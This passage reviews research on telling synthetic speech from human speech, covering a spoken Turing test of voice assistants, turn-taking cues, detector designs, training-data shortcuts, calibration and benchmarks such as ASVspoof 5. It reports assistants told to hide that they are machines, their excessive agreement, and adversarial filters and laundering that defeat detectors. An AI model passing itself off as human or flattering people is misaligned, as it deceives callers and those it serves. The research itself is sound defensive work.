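In a Turing test, a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by its conversation. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) describe their test in *Human or Machine?* as the first for speech-to-speech systems. They collected 1,486 dialogues in English and Chinese, totalling 17.7 hours. In 669, one of 28 volunteers talked to one of nine systems in a recording studio. Another 673 were between two people, some recorded for the study and some taken from existing collections. For the remaining 144, text-to-speech software read scripts one turn at a time in voices cloned from the volunteers.

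Voice assistants often mention that they are assistants, which would have spoiled the test, so before many recordings a facilitator told the system not to reveal its identity and to play a role, such as the volunteer's mother discussing an exam result. In other dialogues, the volunteer opened with an opinion, for instance about people who shower in the morning. The researchers discarded dialogues in which a system still identified itself, answered in the wrong language or became aggressive.

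The listening test used 430 of the dialogues, most of them 20 to 60 seconds long. Players of an online game chose a language, heard five dialogues per round and decided whether the second speaker was a human or a machine. By September 15, 2025, 397 people had made 2,968 judgements. The table shows how often they judged each kind of speaker to be human.

| Speaker judged | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
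| People | 86.7% | 70.0% |
| GPT-4o | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Doubao-Pro 1.5 | 21.9% | 21.9% |
| Hunyuan-TurboS | 20.0% | 20.9% |
| Kimi-K1.5 | 30.8% | 11.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.0% | 13.3% |
| Qwen3 | 6.7% | 16.4% |
| ChatGLM-4.5 | 11.8% | 9.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.9% | not tested |
| iFLYTEK-Spark | not tested | 14.0% |
| Spark-TTS, reading a script | 25.6% | 36.6% |
| Dia, reading a script | 37.8% | not tested |

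Li and colleagues set the pass mark at being judged human 50% of the time, and no system came close. Reaching that mark would not have shown that a system was indistinguishable from a person, because listeners judged real Chinese speakers to be human 70% of the time.

Across both languages, listeners correctly identified 83.6% of the live systems' dialogues, 63.8% of the scripted synthetic ones and 70.3% of the human ones. That gives a d-prime of 1.51 for the live systems and 0.89 for the scripted speech. The scripted value is almost the same as the 0.92 for single voices in the 2026 edition of the online game run by Müller and Choong. The clips and listeners were different, but there is no sign that hearing a whole conversation makes text-to-speech easier to recognise.

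The scripted dialogues had an advantage in their wording, because some scripts were lightly edited real conversations and GPT-4o wrote the others with instructions to include fillers. The published accuracy combines the two kinds. Separate results would show how much a human script helps a synthetic voice, a question Mayor's transcripts leave open.

The English figures need more caution than the Chinese ones. The reported accuracy of judgements of human dialogues is 86.7% in English, 70.0% in Chinese and 70.3% overall, which is possible only if about one in 50 of those judgements was in English. With roughly 1,000 judgements of human dialogues in total, the English rate is probably based on a few dozen at most. Each live system also had only nine test dialogues per language, so Kimi's drop from the highest rate in English to one of the lowest in Chinese may be largely chance.

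Listeners who knew AI best were right 78.8% of the time, compared with 64.2% for those who knew it least, and younger people did better than older ones. Gender, education and the length of the dialogue made little difference, although Barrington and colleagues found that accuracy rose with length for clips of a few seconds. Listeners may get most of the benefit of a longer clip within the first twenty seconds.

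### Why the live systems sounded like machines

To find out what gave the systems away, Li and colleagues had 36 graduate students in AI rate the responding speaker on 18 features, from 1 (machine-like) to 5 (human-like). A rating of 3 meant that the feature was absent or pointed neither way. The features fall into five groups:

| Group | Features |
|---|---|
| Meaning and language habits | memory, logic, correct pronunciation, switching between languages, vagueness, fillers, metaphor |
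| Delivery | rhythm, intonation, stress, expressive sounds |
| Traces of the body | breaths and similar noises, unsteady pronunciation, accent |
| Persona | excessive agreement, written style |
| Emotion | in the words, in the voice |

The systems scored close to people on memory, logic and pronunciation. They did worse on rhythm, intonation and stress, and they seldom used fillers or vague words such as "probably". Their wording conveyed less emotion than people's, and their voices conveyed even less. They also agreed, thanked and apologised too much. When a speaker mentioned plans for five days in Korea, a typical reply was "That's absolutely amazing—fantastic choice!" The same excessive agreement appeared in Mayor's transcripts, so it comes from the language model, and a better voice won't remove it.

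The students did not know which speakers were machines, but three experts who did know then reviewed every rating. The experts changed 29% of the ratings, by an average of two points on the five-point scale. An expert who knows that a voice is synthetic may well hear its intonation as flatter. The scores are therefore good evidence of what experts consider machine-like, but weaker evidence of what listeners in the game noticed.

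None of the 18 features covers when a speaker starts a turn, overlaps or gives a backchannel, so a system with poor turn-taking would have lost points only indirectly.

### Software as the judge

Li and colleagues also gave the 430 test dialogues to nine general AI models that accept audio. The models averaged 45% accuracy, compared with 73% for the human listeners. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 63%. Always answering "machine" would have scored 67%, because two thirds of the dialogues contained a machine.

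Some of the models could partly distinguish synthetic dialogues from human ones but were strongly biased towards one answer. GPT-4o's audio model accepted 96% of the human dialogues as human but caught only 27% of the live systems, which gives a d-prime of 1.2. Gemini caught 73% of the live systems but wrongly flagged 42% of the human dialogues, for a d-prime of 0.8. By that measure, GPT-4o separated live systems from people better than Gemini did, although its overall accuracy was much lower. GPT-4o caught only one of the 144 scripted synthetic dialogues, so correcting its bias would not have made it good at detecting those.

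The researchers then trained their own judge from Qwen2.5-Omni, one of the nine models. It estimates the 18 ratings first and combines them into a verdict. For each feature the model produces a number z, and a series of rising cut-points divides the number line into the five ratings. The probability of a rating of i or lower is

P(rating ≤ i) = σ(cut-point i − z)

where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A higher z thus makes high ratings more likely, and the model learns that 4 lies between 3 and 5 instead of treating the ratings as five unrelated labels. A final step gives each feature a weight and adds them up, so a user can see which features led to a verdict.

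This judge correctly classified 96% of the test dialogues, including 93% of the scripted synthetic ones, a type absent from its training data. Training Qwen2.5-Omni directly to answer "human" or "machine" gave only 57% accuracy. The 96% was the best result from a search through 120,000 combinations of settings. Five runs with fixed settings averaged 91% overall and 82% on the scripted dialogues. These averages may be a better guide to what another team would get.

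The experts' corrections made the judge considerably more accurate. When Li and colleagues trained it on the original ratings instead, accuracy fell to 88%, and on 64 genuine telephone calls from another collection it fell from 98% to 63%. Experts who know the answers can legitimately help train a detector, provided the test dialogues are separate. But the judge still had a fairly easy task, because all the live systems came from the same recording project and many of the human dialogues came from other collections. It was 95% to 98% accurate on three outside collections, which is reassuring, although each contributed only 64 dialogues and only one contained synthetic speech.

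### What the spoken test left out

Li and colleagues removed many human dialogues with interruptions, because most of the systems couldn't produce them. They also dropped dialogues in which one person did most of the talking, and adjusted the gaps between turns in the rest so that network delays wouldn't reveal the machines. The gaps in the scripted dialogues were all between 180 and 230 milliseconds. These steps make the comparison of voices and wording fairer, but they leave timing almost untested. Unedited recordings would probably have made both the slower systems and the humans easier to recognise.

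The listeners also only overheard the conversations, so they couldn't ask a question, change the subject or interrupt. In a test of written chats that Li and colleagues cite, Rathi and colleagues (2024) found that people who read a conversation without taking part judged GPT-4 to be human more often than they did real people. The volunteers who talked to the systems knew they were talking to machines, which may have changed how they spoke.

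The systems date from 2024 and 2025, and their only instruction to act human was a simple spoken prompt. A fraudster could choose a newer system and refine its instructions over hundreds of calls. The 7% to 31% range therefore reflects what those assistants achieved in mid-2025 and is a poor estimate of how often a purpose-built voice agent would pass in late 2026.

### Talking to the machine

Live conversation includes the timing that the spoken Turing test removed. In *Talking Turns*, Arora, Lu and colleagues (2025) had 11 people, mostly themselves and their colleagues, talk to Moshi and to a turn-by-turn voice assistant in sessions of about five minutes, and recorded roughly four hours with each system. The participants didn't have to guess whether they were talking to a machine, so the study shows differences a caller could notice without testing whether callers would notice them.

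The turn-by-turn assistant left the longest silences, with gaps between speakers taking up 32% of the conversation, compared with 12% for Moshi. Moshi's clearest fault was that it kept talking when participants interrupted. It gave up the turn only 17% of the time, compared with 64% for people in Switchboard calls. Participants often started speaking when Moshi had only paused, because its voice gave few cues that it would continue.

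Both systems also produced far fewer backchannels than people did. Arora and colleagues divided the recordings into 40-millisecond steps. During another person's turn, people began a backchannel in 0.30% of steps in Switchboard, or about 4.5 times a minute, and in 0.09% of steps in other human recordings. Both systems did so in 0.01% of steps, or about once every seven minutes, though this rate is only approximate because such a small percentage has been rounded.

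Interrupting a suspicious caller, or telling a long story and listening for an "mm-hm", would therefore have exposed many systems of that generation. Interruption is already a weaker test, because newer systems such as Qwen3-Omni-D2 handle it far better than Moshi did. Backchannels may remain useful for longer, but some people listen in silence, and the rate of backchannels differed more than threefold between the two sets of human recordings.

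## How automatic detectors work

Most automatic detectors look for traces of synthesis in the sound itself, usually a few seconds at a time, and do not analyze turn-taking or wording. Their designs have changed greatly since 2019, but every detector still depends on how the genuine and synthetic clips in its training data happened to differ.

### From recording to verdict

*Do Layer Rankings Survive Silence Trimming?* (Elabid and Arar, 2026) describes a simple detector. If a newsroom ran it on a six-second voice message, recorded in stereo at 44,100 samples a second, the detector would first merge the two channels and resample the message to 16,000 samples a second, which removes all sound above 8,000 hertz (vibrations a second). It would then keep the middle four seconds, or 64,000 samples, and rescale them so that every clip has the same peak level.

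The next step is feature extraction. WavLM, a speech model from Microsoft, converts each 20 milliseconds of the message into a set of 768 numbers, producing about 200 sets. The detector averages these into a single set, and a small neural network, the classifier, combines its 768 numbers into one score. If the score is 62 and the newsroom's threshold is 50, the detector labels the message "synthetic".

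Elabid and Arar trained only the classifier to detect fakes, using 25,380 clips labelled as real or fake. During training, software scores these clips and repeatedly adjusts the classifier's internal weights to reduce its errors.

Each step also loses information. Averaging over time removes most of the order of events, so a reply that came too soon would hardly affect this detector's score. A four-second clip may contain only one of the speakers, so longer recordings need to be scored window by window.

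### Three generations of detectors

The oldest of the three designs relies on features that engineers chose by hand. A common choice is linear frequency cepstral coefficients (LFCC), which summarise how a sound's energy is spread across evenly spaced frequency bands. In the version that *ASVspoof 2021* (2021) describes, 20 numbers capture the energy and spectral shape of each 20-millisecond frame, and 40 more capture how those numbers change over time. *An Empirical Study on Channel Effects for Synthetic Voice Spoofing Countermeasure Systems* (2021) uses 750 overlapping frames per clip, so about 7.5 seconds of speech becomes a grid of 45,000 numbers. A light convolutional neural network (LCNN) then scans the grid for small patterns. This combination, LFCC-LCNN, can pick up blurred or missing spectral detail, but LFCC leaves out most of the information about phase, which is how the waves that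 make up a sound line up in time.

Second-generation networks start from the waveform, so they can still use phase. *End-to-end anti-spoofing with RawNet2* (Tak, Patino and colleagues, 2020) adapted a network from speaker recognition. Its first layer splits four seconds of sound into 128 frequency bands, and later layers learn which patterns to extract. RawNet2 did worse overall than a detector with spectral features, but on A17, a voice conversion system that most detectors of the time missed, its best version had about half the detection cost (0.18 against 0.35). Combining the two kinds of detector lowered the equal error rate from 3.5% to 1.1%, so they must have used partly different evidence. Tak and colleagues suspect that RawNet2 picked up phase errors and the occasional clicks in A17's speech.

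*AASIST* (Jung, Heo and colleagues, 2021) presents a detector, developed from similar networks, that keeps separate descriptions of frequency bands and moments in time. The detector learns how strongly each band and each moment should influence the others, so a flaw confined to one band at one moment can affect the score without the rest of the clip diluting it. The full network has 297,000 adjustable weights. A light version has 85,000 and takes up 332 kilobytes, small enough for a phone.

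Third-generation detectors start with a large model already trained on genuine speech. In *Automatic speaker verification spoofing and deepfake detection using wav2vec 2.0*, Tak, Todisco and colleagues (2022) used XLS-R, a version of wav2vec 2.0 with about 300 million weights, trained on recordings in 128 languages. In that training, parts of each recording are hidden, and the model learns to pick the correct content for each gap from among decoys. This needs no labels, so developers can use far more speech than any collection of fakes contains. Tak and colleagues then attached AASIST and trained both parts on labelled clips, a step called fine-tuning. The resulting detector had an equal error rate of 0.82% on a test with telephone transmission, compared with 9.26% for the best official baseline.

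These large models can draw on speech sounds and voice quality as well as fine acoustic detail. But nobody can say what most of WavLM's 768 numbers mean, so a court or an editor has no explanation to check when a score is high.

### Traces that synthesis leaves

Many speech generators produce sound that is too smooth, partly because a model that minimises its average squared error predicts average values. If a sound has an energy of 1 in half of the training recordings and 3 in the other half, the model will predict 2, a value that never occurs in the real speech. Sun and colleagues list accent, creaky voice and the lengthening of sounds at the end of a phrase among the details that generators rarely model explicitly.

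*Toward Interpretable Speech Deepfake Detection using Artifact-Specific Experts and Calibrated Detection Scores* (Negroni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes five small detectors trained without any synthetic speech. Each learned to tell genuine recordings from copies with one simulated flaw. The researchers then tested the detectors on speech from real generators, including those in two newer collections, ASVspoof 5 and SpoofCeleb.

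| Flaw | Typical cause | How common it was |
|---|---|---|
| Over-smooth spectrum | models that predict averages | still common in newer systems |
| Degraded phase | vocoders that don't reproduce phase well | still common in newer systems |
| Sudden energy drops or blank silences | joined fragments, older statistical models | mostly gone from newer systems |
| Narrow extra tones | upsampling inside neural vocoders | in a few newer systems |
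| Jumps in pitch | joined fragments | weak even in the 2019 collection |

Generators that use the same vocoder, the program that produces the final waveform, may share its flaws. These detectors also found apparent flaws in some genuine SpoofCeleb recordings, which come from uncontrolled settings, so such a flaw is evidence that a recording is synthetic but doesn't prove it.

Systems that generate codec tokens leave different traces, which are the rounding errors of the codebooks. Singh, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models*, tested detectors on 12,000 clips from three recent generators. One was Dia2, a dialogue system that keeps earlier turns in memory and so avoids the seams of joined clips. Detectors that worked well on one generator often failed on another. The exception was a proprietary detector from UncovAI, the researchers'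 own company, so that result needs independent confirmation. Codec traces are also limited evidence of synthesis, because genuine speech that has passed through a neural codec could carry them too.

A classifier learns only the differences that reduce its errors in training. If every synthetic training clip contains the same extra tone, the classifier can rely on the tone without learning to use over-smooth spectra as well. It may then miss clips from a new generator that doesn't produce the tone. For example, a detector with spectral features missed many clips from the generator A17 after training on other generators. The same type of detector caught them once its training data included A17, so the features already contained the evidence. Singh and colleagues cite a similar result for codecs, in which training on codec-based speech instead of vocoder speech lowered the average equal error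 rate by 41.4%.

### Shortcuts in the training data

Some differences between genuine and synthetic clips come from how researchers assembled a collection, not from synthesis. A detector that relies on these differences as a shortcut will score well on that collection and badly elsewhere.

The best-known shortcut is silence, which also misled a detector in the 2021 listening game. In *Speech is Silver, Silence is Golden*, Müller, Dieckmann and colleagues (2021) found that the genuine clips in ASVspoof 2019 have longer silences at the beginning and end than the synthetic ones. Developers usually trim silence from the recordings they use to train text-to-speech software, so its output has little. A small network given only the length of each clip's opening silence reached an equal error rate of 15.1%. When the researchers trained RawNet2 on trimmed clips, its error rate rose from 3.6% to 15.5%.

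The content of a silence can be a fairer clue than its length. A microphone in a real room always records faint noise, whereas some synthesisers output exact zeros, as *Phonetically Explainable Speech Deepfake Detection* (2026) notes. But a clean-up program can also blank the pauses in a genuine recording, so this clue can mislead too. The pattern in length is reversed in another collection, FakeAVCeleb, where *DeepFake Doctor* (2025) found the extra opening silence in clips with synthetic audio. A detector that learned from one of these collections that silence suggests a genuine clip would be applying the wrong rule to the other.

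Large speech models haven't solved the problem. Elabid and Arar trained a separate classifier on each of WavLM's 12 layers using clips with the silence left in, then trimmed the silence from only the test clips. The equal error rate rose by 6.3 to 19.9 percentage points, depending on the layer. WavLM had been trained only on genuine speech, so the shortcut must have come from the labelled clips used to train the classifiers.

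Rubio, Bello and colleagues (2026) compared possible remedies in *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures*. They altered the silence at the start of every test clip, both genuine and synthetic, and measured the change in detection cost, which combines misses and false alarms at a fixed threshold. The last column below is calculated from the relative changes they report.

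| Training data | Cost on unchanged clips | Cost with altered silence |
|---|---|---|
| ASVspoof 2019 | 0.004 | about 0.26 |
| ASVspoof 2019 and ASVspoof 5 | 0.006 | about 0.10 |
| ASVspoof 2019, with silence often trimmed and other variations added | 0.203 | about 0.18 |

Rubio and colleagues conclude that more data doesn't remove a shortcut if the new data has the same bias. The second detector's cost rose about sixteenfold, which supports their conclusion, but it remained lower than the third detector's. Trimming made the third detector insensitive to silence, but that detector was not the most accurate. It was also trained with added noise and simulated telephone compression, so trimming may not be the main reason for its high cost on unchanged clips.

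Loudness can become a shortcut in the same way. Rubio found that adding the ASVspoof 5 training clips made differences in signal power a better predictor of the label. Detectors trained on the larger set were also more sensitive to added noise. Elabid and Arar rescaled every clip to the same peak, which removes the simplest version of this cue but not differences between loud and quiet passages within a clip.

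### The ImageCLEF 2026 sample-rate rule

People can deliberately build a shortcut into a detector. ImageCLEF, a yearly series of public contests in analysing images and other media, asked teams in 2026 to label 11,520 audio files as real or fake. Many of the fakes came from other participants. *Multi-Backbone Self-Supervised Ensembles for Audio Deepfake Detection* (Kim, Kim and Woo, 2026) combines four pretrained speech models, including WavLM and XLS-R. The researchers left these models unchanged and trained only simple classifiers, because they had just 480 genuine and 2,400 synthetic clips.

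All the team's genuine examples were stored at 16,000 samples a second, but 1,440 of the test files (12.5%) were at 22,050 or 24,000. The team reasoned that these were probably fakes from participants who hadn't converted their output, and labelled them all fake regardless of how they sounded.

The submission detected every fake from other participants and 97% of the organisers' own. It made no errors on one set of genuine recordings from the organisers but wrongly flagged 11.25% of a second set the team had never had access to.

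Kim and colleagues suggest that some of those unfamiliar recordings had other sample rates and that the rule therefore labelled them fake. They call this plausible but not demonstrated, and point out that 11.25% is close to 12.5%. That is weak evidence, because 12.5% is the share among all test files, including fakes, and the organisers haven't published the sample rates of the genuine ones. The team also credits the rule with the perfect score on the first genuine set, but the paper describes applying the rule after the team's other decisions. If so, the rule could only change "real" to "fake", which can't improve a score on genuine recordings.

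The team's threshold is another possible cause. The team used a quota rather than a fixed score, calling the 960 least suspicious files real and the rest fake. If the test contained more than 960 genuine files, even a perfect detector would have raised some false alarms. Rescoring the second genuine set without the rule, and then without the quota, would show how much each contributed, but only the organisers have the labels needed.

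The rule made sense in a contest where the known genuine files shared one format. Genuine podcasts often have 44,100 or 48,000 samples a second, so a newsroom that distrusted every rate other than 16,000 would flag most of them. Detectors normally resample everything to one rate, which removes the original rate from the file's header but not all of its effects on the sound. For example, a telephone recording made at 8,000 samples a second still has almost no sound above 4,000 hertz after conversion to 16,000.

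### Training with noise and compression

Developers often add noise, echo or compression to training clips while keeping their labels, a method called augmentation. The detector then trains on genuine and synthetic speech with the same defects, so poor sound quality no longer helps it tell them apart. In 2022 experiments by Tak and colleagues, distortions that imitate telephone equipment worked best for telephone audio, while steady background noise worked best for compressed media files.

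Augmentation helps detectors handle differences in recording and transmission, but it doesn't expose them to the traces of a generator missing from the training data. Its benefit for transmission can also be modest. In Rubio's tests, GSM, an older mobile-phone codec, raised detection cost by 81% for a detector trained with added noise and by 68% for one also trained on simulated telephone codecs.

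Kim and colleagues tried five kinds of augmentation at ImageCLEF and saw no improvement. Their test clips came from the same generators as their training clips, and the AUC was already 0.9985, which left little room to improve. The result is weak evidence about whether augmentation would have helped with unfamiliar recordings.

### Calibrating the score

A raw score of 70 has no fixed meaning, even if it looks like a percentage. Calibration converts it into a likelihood ratio, which states how many times more probable that score is for a synthetic clip than for a genuine one. A ratio of 1 favours neither. Negroni and colleagues prefer this form for forensic work because it separates the evidence, which an examiner reports, from the decision, which a court or a bank makes. The decision rule is to flag a clip when

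likelihood ratio > (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss) × (share of genuine clips / share of synthetic clips)

If one call in 100 is synthetic and a miss is weighted 20 times as heavily as a false alarm, the threshold is (1/20) × (99/1), or about 5.

One of the methods that Negroni and colleagues tested assumes that genuine and synthetic scores follow bell curves of equal width. The natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio is then a × score + b, where

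a = (synthetic mean − genuine mean) / (standard deviation)²

b = −a × (synthetic mean + genuine mean) / 2

A hypothetical detector gives genuine clips an average score of 30 and synthetic ones 70, with a standard deviation of 20 for both, so a = 0.1 and b = −5. A score of 50 gives a logarithm of 0 and a ratio of 1, while a score of 70 gives a logarithm of 2 and a ratio of about 7.4, enough to flag the call. If a new telephone system raises every score by 20 points, a clip that would have scored 50 will score 70, and its ratio will be about 7.4 instead of 1. Recalibrating with labelled calls from the new system corrects this.

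The calibration clips have to resemble the audio the detector will be used on. Negroni and colleagues compared four sets of clips on the ASVspoof 2019 test, and the only one that gave acceptable ratios pooled several types of fake from the training part of the same collection. Simulated flaws and fakes from a 2015 collection gave worse results than reporting a ratio of 1 for every clip. The number of clips mattered much less, and 50 of each type of fake were enough. The ImageCLEF team had no labelled examples of the unfamiliar audio, and every attempt it made to adjust the scores worsened the results.

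### Keeping a detector up to date

When a generator's traces are missing from a detector's training data, the direct remedy is to retrain the detector on new examples, as it was for A17, but someone has to keep collecting them. BitMind does this for images and video through an open competition where some participants produce fakes and others submit detectors. In *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection*, Miyachi and Uys (2026) tested successive versions of BitMind's own product on generators absent from the oldest version's training data. AUC rose from 0.842 to 0.902 for images and from 0.864 to 0.936 for video.

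Later versions may have been trained on output from those same generators, so the gain is better evidence that recent examples help than that the detectors can recognise entirely new generators. The study didn't test audio. Even after updates, the scores were much less reliable estimates of the probability that a file was fake if it had been heavily altered or recompressed. A detector for telephone calls would therefore need labelled recordings of recent calls as well as samples from recent generators.

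## What detection benchmarks measure and what detectors score

A detection benchmark is a fixed set of genuine and synthetic clips that developers can use to compare detectors. On a public leaderboard that combines 14 such sets, the best detector of mid-2026 had an equal error rate of about 1.5%. On a set of social media clips published in March 2026, eleven detectors had rates between 40% and 50%, close to chance. The detectors' old training data explains much of the second result, but a leading commercial detector also makes far more errors on social media clips than on audiobook recordings.

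### How researchers built ASVspoof 5

The makers of a benchmark choose the genuine recordings, the generators that imitate them, any noise or compression, the clips that developers may train on and the method of scoring. ASVspoof, a series of public contests that began in 2015, has changed all of these. Its first edition covered text-to-speech and voice conversion, the 2019 edition introduced neural generators, and the 2021 edition added telephone transmission and compression. These editions used genuine speech from about 100 people recorded in studio conditions.

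*ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2024) describes a more varied design for the fifth edition. The genuine speech comes from nearly 2,000 volunteers who recorded English audiobooks on their own equipment. The organisers split these speakers into three groups. Contributors built text-to-speech systems from the first group's recordings, and the organisers trained trial detectors on the output. Other contributors built generators from the second group's recordings, tested them against the trial detectors and adjusted them to be harder to detect. They then used these generators to clone the third group's voices.

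The collection has 32 types of fake, with eight used for training, eight for development and 16 for the test. No type appears in more than one part, although several test types are variants of development ones. The test set has 138,688 genuine and 542,086 synthetic clips. Many of these were compressed or sent through a telephone system, while the training clips were not. The organisers cut the silence from the start and end of the test clips so that detectors can't rely on it, which inflated scores on the 2019 collection.

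Besides the equal error rate, the contest uses a cost that reflects assumed working conditions. The organisers assumed that 5% of clips are synthetic and that accepting a fake costs ten times as much as rejecting a genuine clip. After scaling, this gives

cost = 1.9 × false alarm rate + miss rate

where 1.9 is (1/10) × (95/5). A detector that accepts every clip raises no false alarms and misses every fake, so its cost is 1.

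### What the 53 teams achieved

A later paper also titled *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2026) analyses the results of 53 teams. In the closed condition, teams could train only on the contest's data. In the open condition, they could add other recordings and large pretrained speech models, provided these did not overlap with the test data. The organisers supplied two older designs, AASIST and RawNet2, for comparison.

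| Detector | Condition | Equal error rate | Lowest cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best team | open | 2.59% | 0.075 |
| Best team | closed | 8.61% | 0.244 |
| AASIST | closed | 29.12% | 0.711 |
| RawNet2 | closed | 36.04% | 0.827 |

The lowest cost depends on choosing the best threshold after seeing the answers. At the threshold the organisers had fixed in advance, the best open system accepted every clip, including the fakes, so its cost was 1. A bank using the system at that threshold would have had no protection against fakes. The threshold was meant for log-likelihood ratios, but the system's scores ran from 0 to 1. A simple conversion would have fixed most of the problem.

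Compression with Encodec, a neural codec, hurt detection most, followed by codecs with telephone bandwidth. On Encodec clips, the best closed system had a detection cost of 0.35, and the next best had 0.55. Among the better half of open systems, the median cost was 0.26 with Encodec and below 0.2 for the other types of compression. Genuine speech can also carry codec traces, so some of these errors may be genuine clips that detectors flagged as synthetic.

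Seven of the 16 test types also had an adversarial filter, which alters a fake to mislead software. Malafide targets detectors, and Malacopula targets systems that verify a speaker's identity. *USTC-KXDIGIT System Description for ASVspoof5 Challenge* (2024), from the team with the best open result, reports the team's costs for each type in the contest's second track, which combines detection with speaker verification. Malafide raised the cost for one text-to-speech system from 0.039 to 0.059, and both filters together raised it to 0.078. For one voice conversion system, Malacopula raised the cost from 0.044 to 0.083.

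Those losses are smaller than the effect of a hard-to-detect generator. The same team's cost was 0.197 for unfiltered clones from YourTTS, an older system that was also the hardest for open-condition teams in general. Forensic examiners caught nearly all of the English YourTTS sentences in the test described earlier, so software may struggle with fakes that trained listeners find fairly easy. A generator's age is a poor guide to how detectable it is. MaryTTS, an even older system that joins recorded fragments, was the hardest type in the closed condition but among the easiest in the open one.

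### Losses on unfamiliar collections

After the contest, the organisers asked the five best open-condition teams to run their systems on other collections, and four agreed. On a sample of ASVspoof 5, the four systems had equal error rates of 3.3% to 4.3%. Their rates were between 10% and 27%, apart from one result of 6.9%, on samples from earlier ASVspoof editions and from In-the-Wild, which has about 38 hours of genuine and fake English speech by celebrities and politicians. The detectors did worse on these samples because the clips were unfamiliar, even though many of the older fakes are cruder than those in ASVspoof 5.

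Li, Xue and colleagues (*ML-ITW*, 2026) measured how much the training data matters. They trained the same detector design, XLS-R with AASIST, separately on eight datasets. They then tested each version on ASVspoof 2019, In-the-Wild and their own dataset, ML-ITW, which contains social media clips in 14 languages. The table shows equal error rates for five of the eight versions.

| Training collection | ASVspoof 2019 | In-the-Wild | ML-ITW |
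|---|---|---|---|
| ASVspoof 2019 | 0.2% | 7.3% | 49.4% |
| ASVspoof 5 | 16.9% | 14.4% | 42.9% |
| Codecfake | 2.0% | 5.1% | 35.9% |
| SpeechFake | 10.6% | 2.6% | 32.9% |
| SpoofCeleb | 20.8% | 3.6% | 27.7% |

The five versions of the detector had the same architecture but different training data. The version trained on ASVspoof 2019 was almost perfect on that collection's test and no better than chance on ML-ITW. Training on SpoofCeleb, whose genuine recordings come from uncontrolled settings, gave the best result on ML-ITW and the worst of the five on ASVspoof 2019. A detector's error rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing its training data.

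One detector design also did worse on SpeechFake, a 2025 collection from about 40 generation tools, when it was trained on a different dataset. Its equal error rate on SpeechFake's test clips was 3.54% after training on SpeechFake and 23.78% after training on ASVspoof 2019. *Benchmarking Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (Selvarajan, Verma and colleagues, 2026) quotes these figures from the SpeechFake paper.

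More varied training data helps, up to a point. *Multilingual Dataset Integration Strategies for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2025) reports that the error rate on In-the-Wild fell from 35.61% to 8.42% after the developers combined six training collections and adjusted clip length. Their system still made errors on "laundered" audio, which has been processed to hide traces of synthesis, and wrongly flagged genuine recordings. Wang and colleagues trained another detector on ASVspoof 5 alone, and its equal error rate averaged 11.7% over 14 test sets. Adding older ASVspoof training data left the average between 11.0% and 11.7%, presumably because the older sets contain the same kind of read English speech.

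### Why Speech DF Arena and ML-ITW disagree

*Speech DF Arena* (Dowerah, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2025) introduces a leaderboard of detectors tested on 14 public datasets, including In-the-Wild and several ASVspoof editions. The leaderboard ranks them by pooled equal error rate, which combines the scores from all 14 datasets and applies one threshold. This penalises a detector whose scores shift from one dataset to another. Syntra, a commercial system, had an average equal error rate of 5.8% when each dataset had its own threshold and a pooled rate of 11.3%.

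In September 2025, the pooled rates ranged from 3.0% for Whispeak, another commercial system, to 43.0%, and the best open-source detector scored 15.7%. By July 2026, the leader was a system trained only on open data, with a pooled rate of 1.454% according to its developers' report, *Teffic-Audio* (2026). That is an accuracy of about 98.5% at the equal-error threshold.

That system's developers state that they trained it on the official training parts of some of the arena's benchmarks, and their list of training data covers the collections behind ten of the 14 test sets. The clearest exceptions are In-the-Wild and SONAR, a set with newer generators. Training this way is legitimate, and the test parts often contain generators that the training parts lack. But the 98.5% comes from a detector already trained on most of these collections' microphones, speakers and processing, and it would probably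 do worse on a collection from a new source.

The detectors that failed on ML-ITW were in the opposite position. Li and colleagues used published versions of the eleven systems where they could, and trained the rest on ASVspoof 2019. Seven of the eleven had equal error rates below 2% on ASVspoof 2019, but on ML-ITW the best of all eleven reached 40.5% and the worst 50.0%. Five of the designs also appear on Speech DF Arena, trained on the same 2019 data, which allows a fairer comparison. The table shows four of them, including RawGAT-ST, a close relative of AASIST. It leaves out XLSR+SLS, whose ML-ITW result is doubtful:

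| Detector trained on ASVspoof 2019 | Speech DF Arena, pooled | ML-ITW |
|---|---|---|
| AASIST | 33.2% | 41.9% |
| RawGAT-ST | 33.9% | 42.1% |
| RawNet2 | 35.7% | 47.6% |
| XLS-R with AASIST | 19.5% | 49.4% |

Old detectors also do badly on the arena, and ML-ITW is even harder for them. Its 24,529 clips come from seven platforms and 180 public figures, and average 4.17 seconds. The platforms compressed every clip, and there is often music or noise behind the voice. The fakes come from unknown and probably commercial generators.

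Language can also raise error rates, though not consistently. One detector had an error rate of 80% on French, meaning it usually scored genuine French clips as more likely to be fake than the actual fakes. It had probably learned a cue that indicated the opposite in its training data. The same detector had an error rate of 1.4% on Hebrew, but the collection contains only 13 Hebrew fakes.

Parts of the ML-ITW results need caution. One system, XLSR+SLS, had an error rate of 40.45% on ASVspoof 2019, where Dowerah and colleagues measured 0.23% for the same system. A setup error seems likely, though the overall range would be the same without that system. The labels are also less certain than in a laboratory collection. A video counted as fake if it included a statement that AI had made the audio, or if the person said something clearly out of character and checks against verified speeches supported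 the suspicion. An impressionist or a skilful edit could meet the second criterion without any AI-generated audio. Software then cut the videos into short clips, and the paper does not mention a check of each one, so a genuine excerpt inside a fake video may have the wrong label.

A newer detector, Neural Defend's ARCAS 290M, does much better on the same clips, with an equal error rate of 11.05% on ML-ITW in the company's own test. At its normal threshold, it catches 78.8% of the fakes and flags 4.3% of the genuine clips. The 40% to 50% range therefore doesn't reflect what the best systems could do in late 2026. But ARCAS 290M has an equal error rate of 0.14% on ASVspoof 5, so most of the difficulty of ML-ITW remains even for a strong detector.

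The detector also misses many fakes by a wide margin. Selvarajan and colleagues report that half of the ML-ITW fakes it missed scored below 0.007 on a scale where 1 means certainly synthetic. Lowering the threshold enough to catch those fakes would also flag many genuine clips. Wrong labels would produce the same pattern, but the detector scores missed fakes just as low in laboratory collections with reliable labels, so labelling errors are unlikely to be the full explanation.

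### Deepfake-Eval-2024

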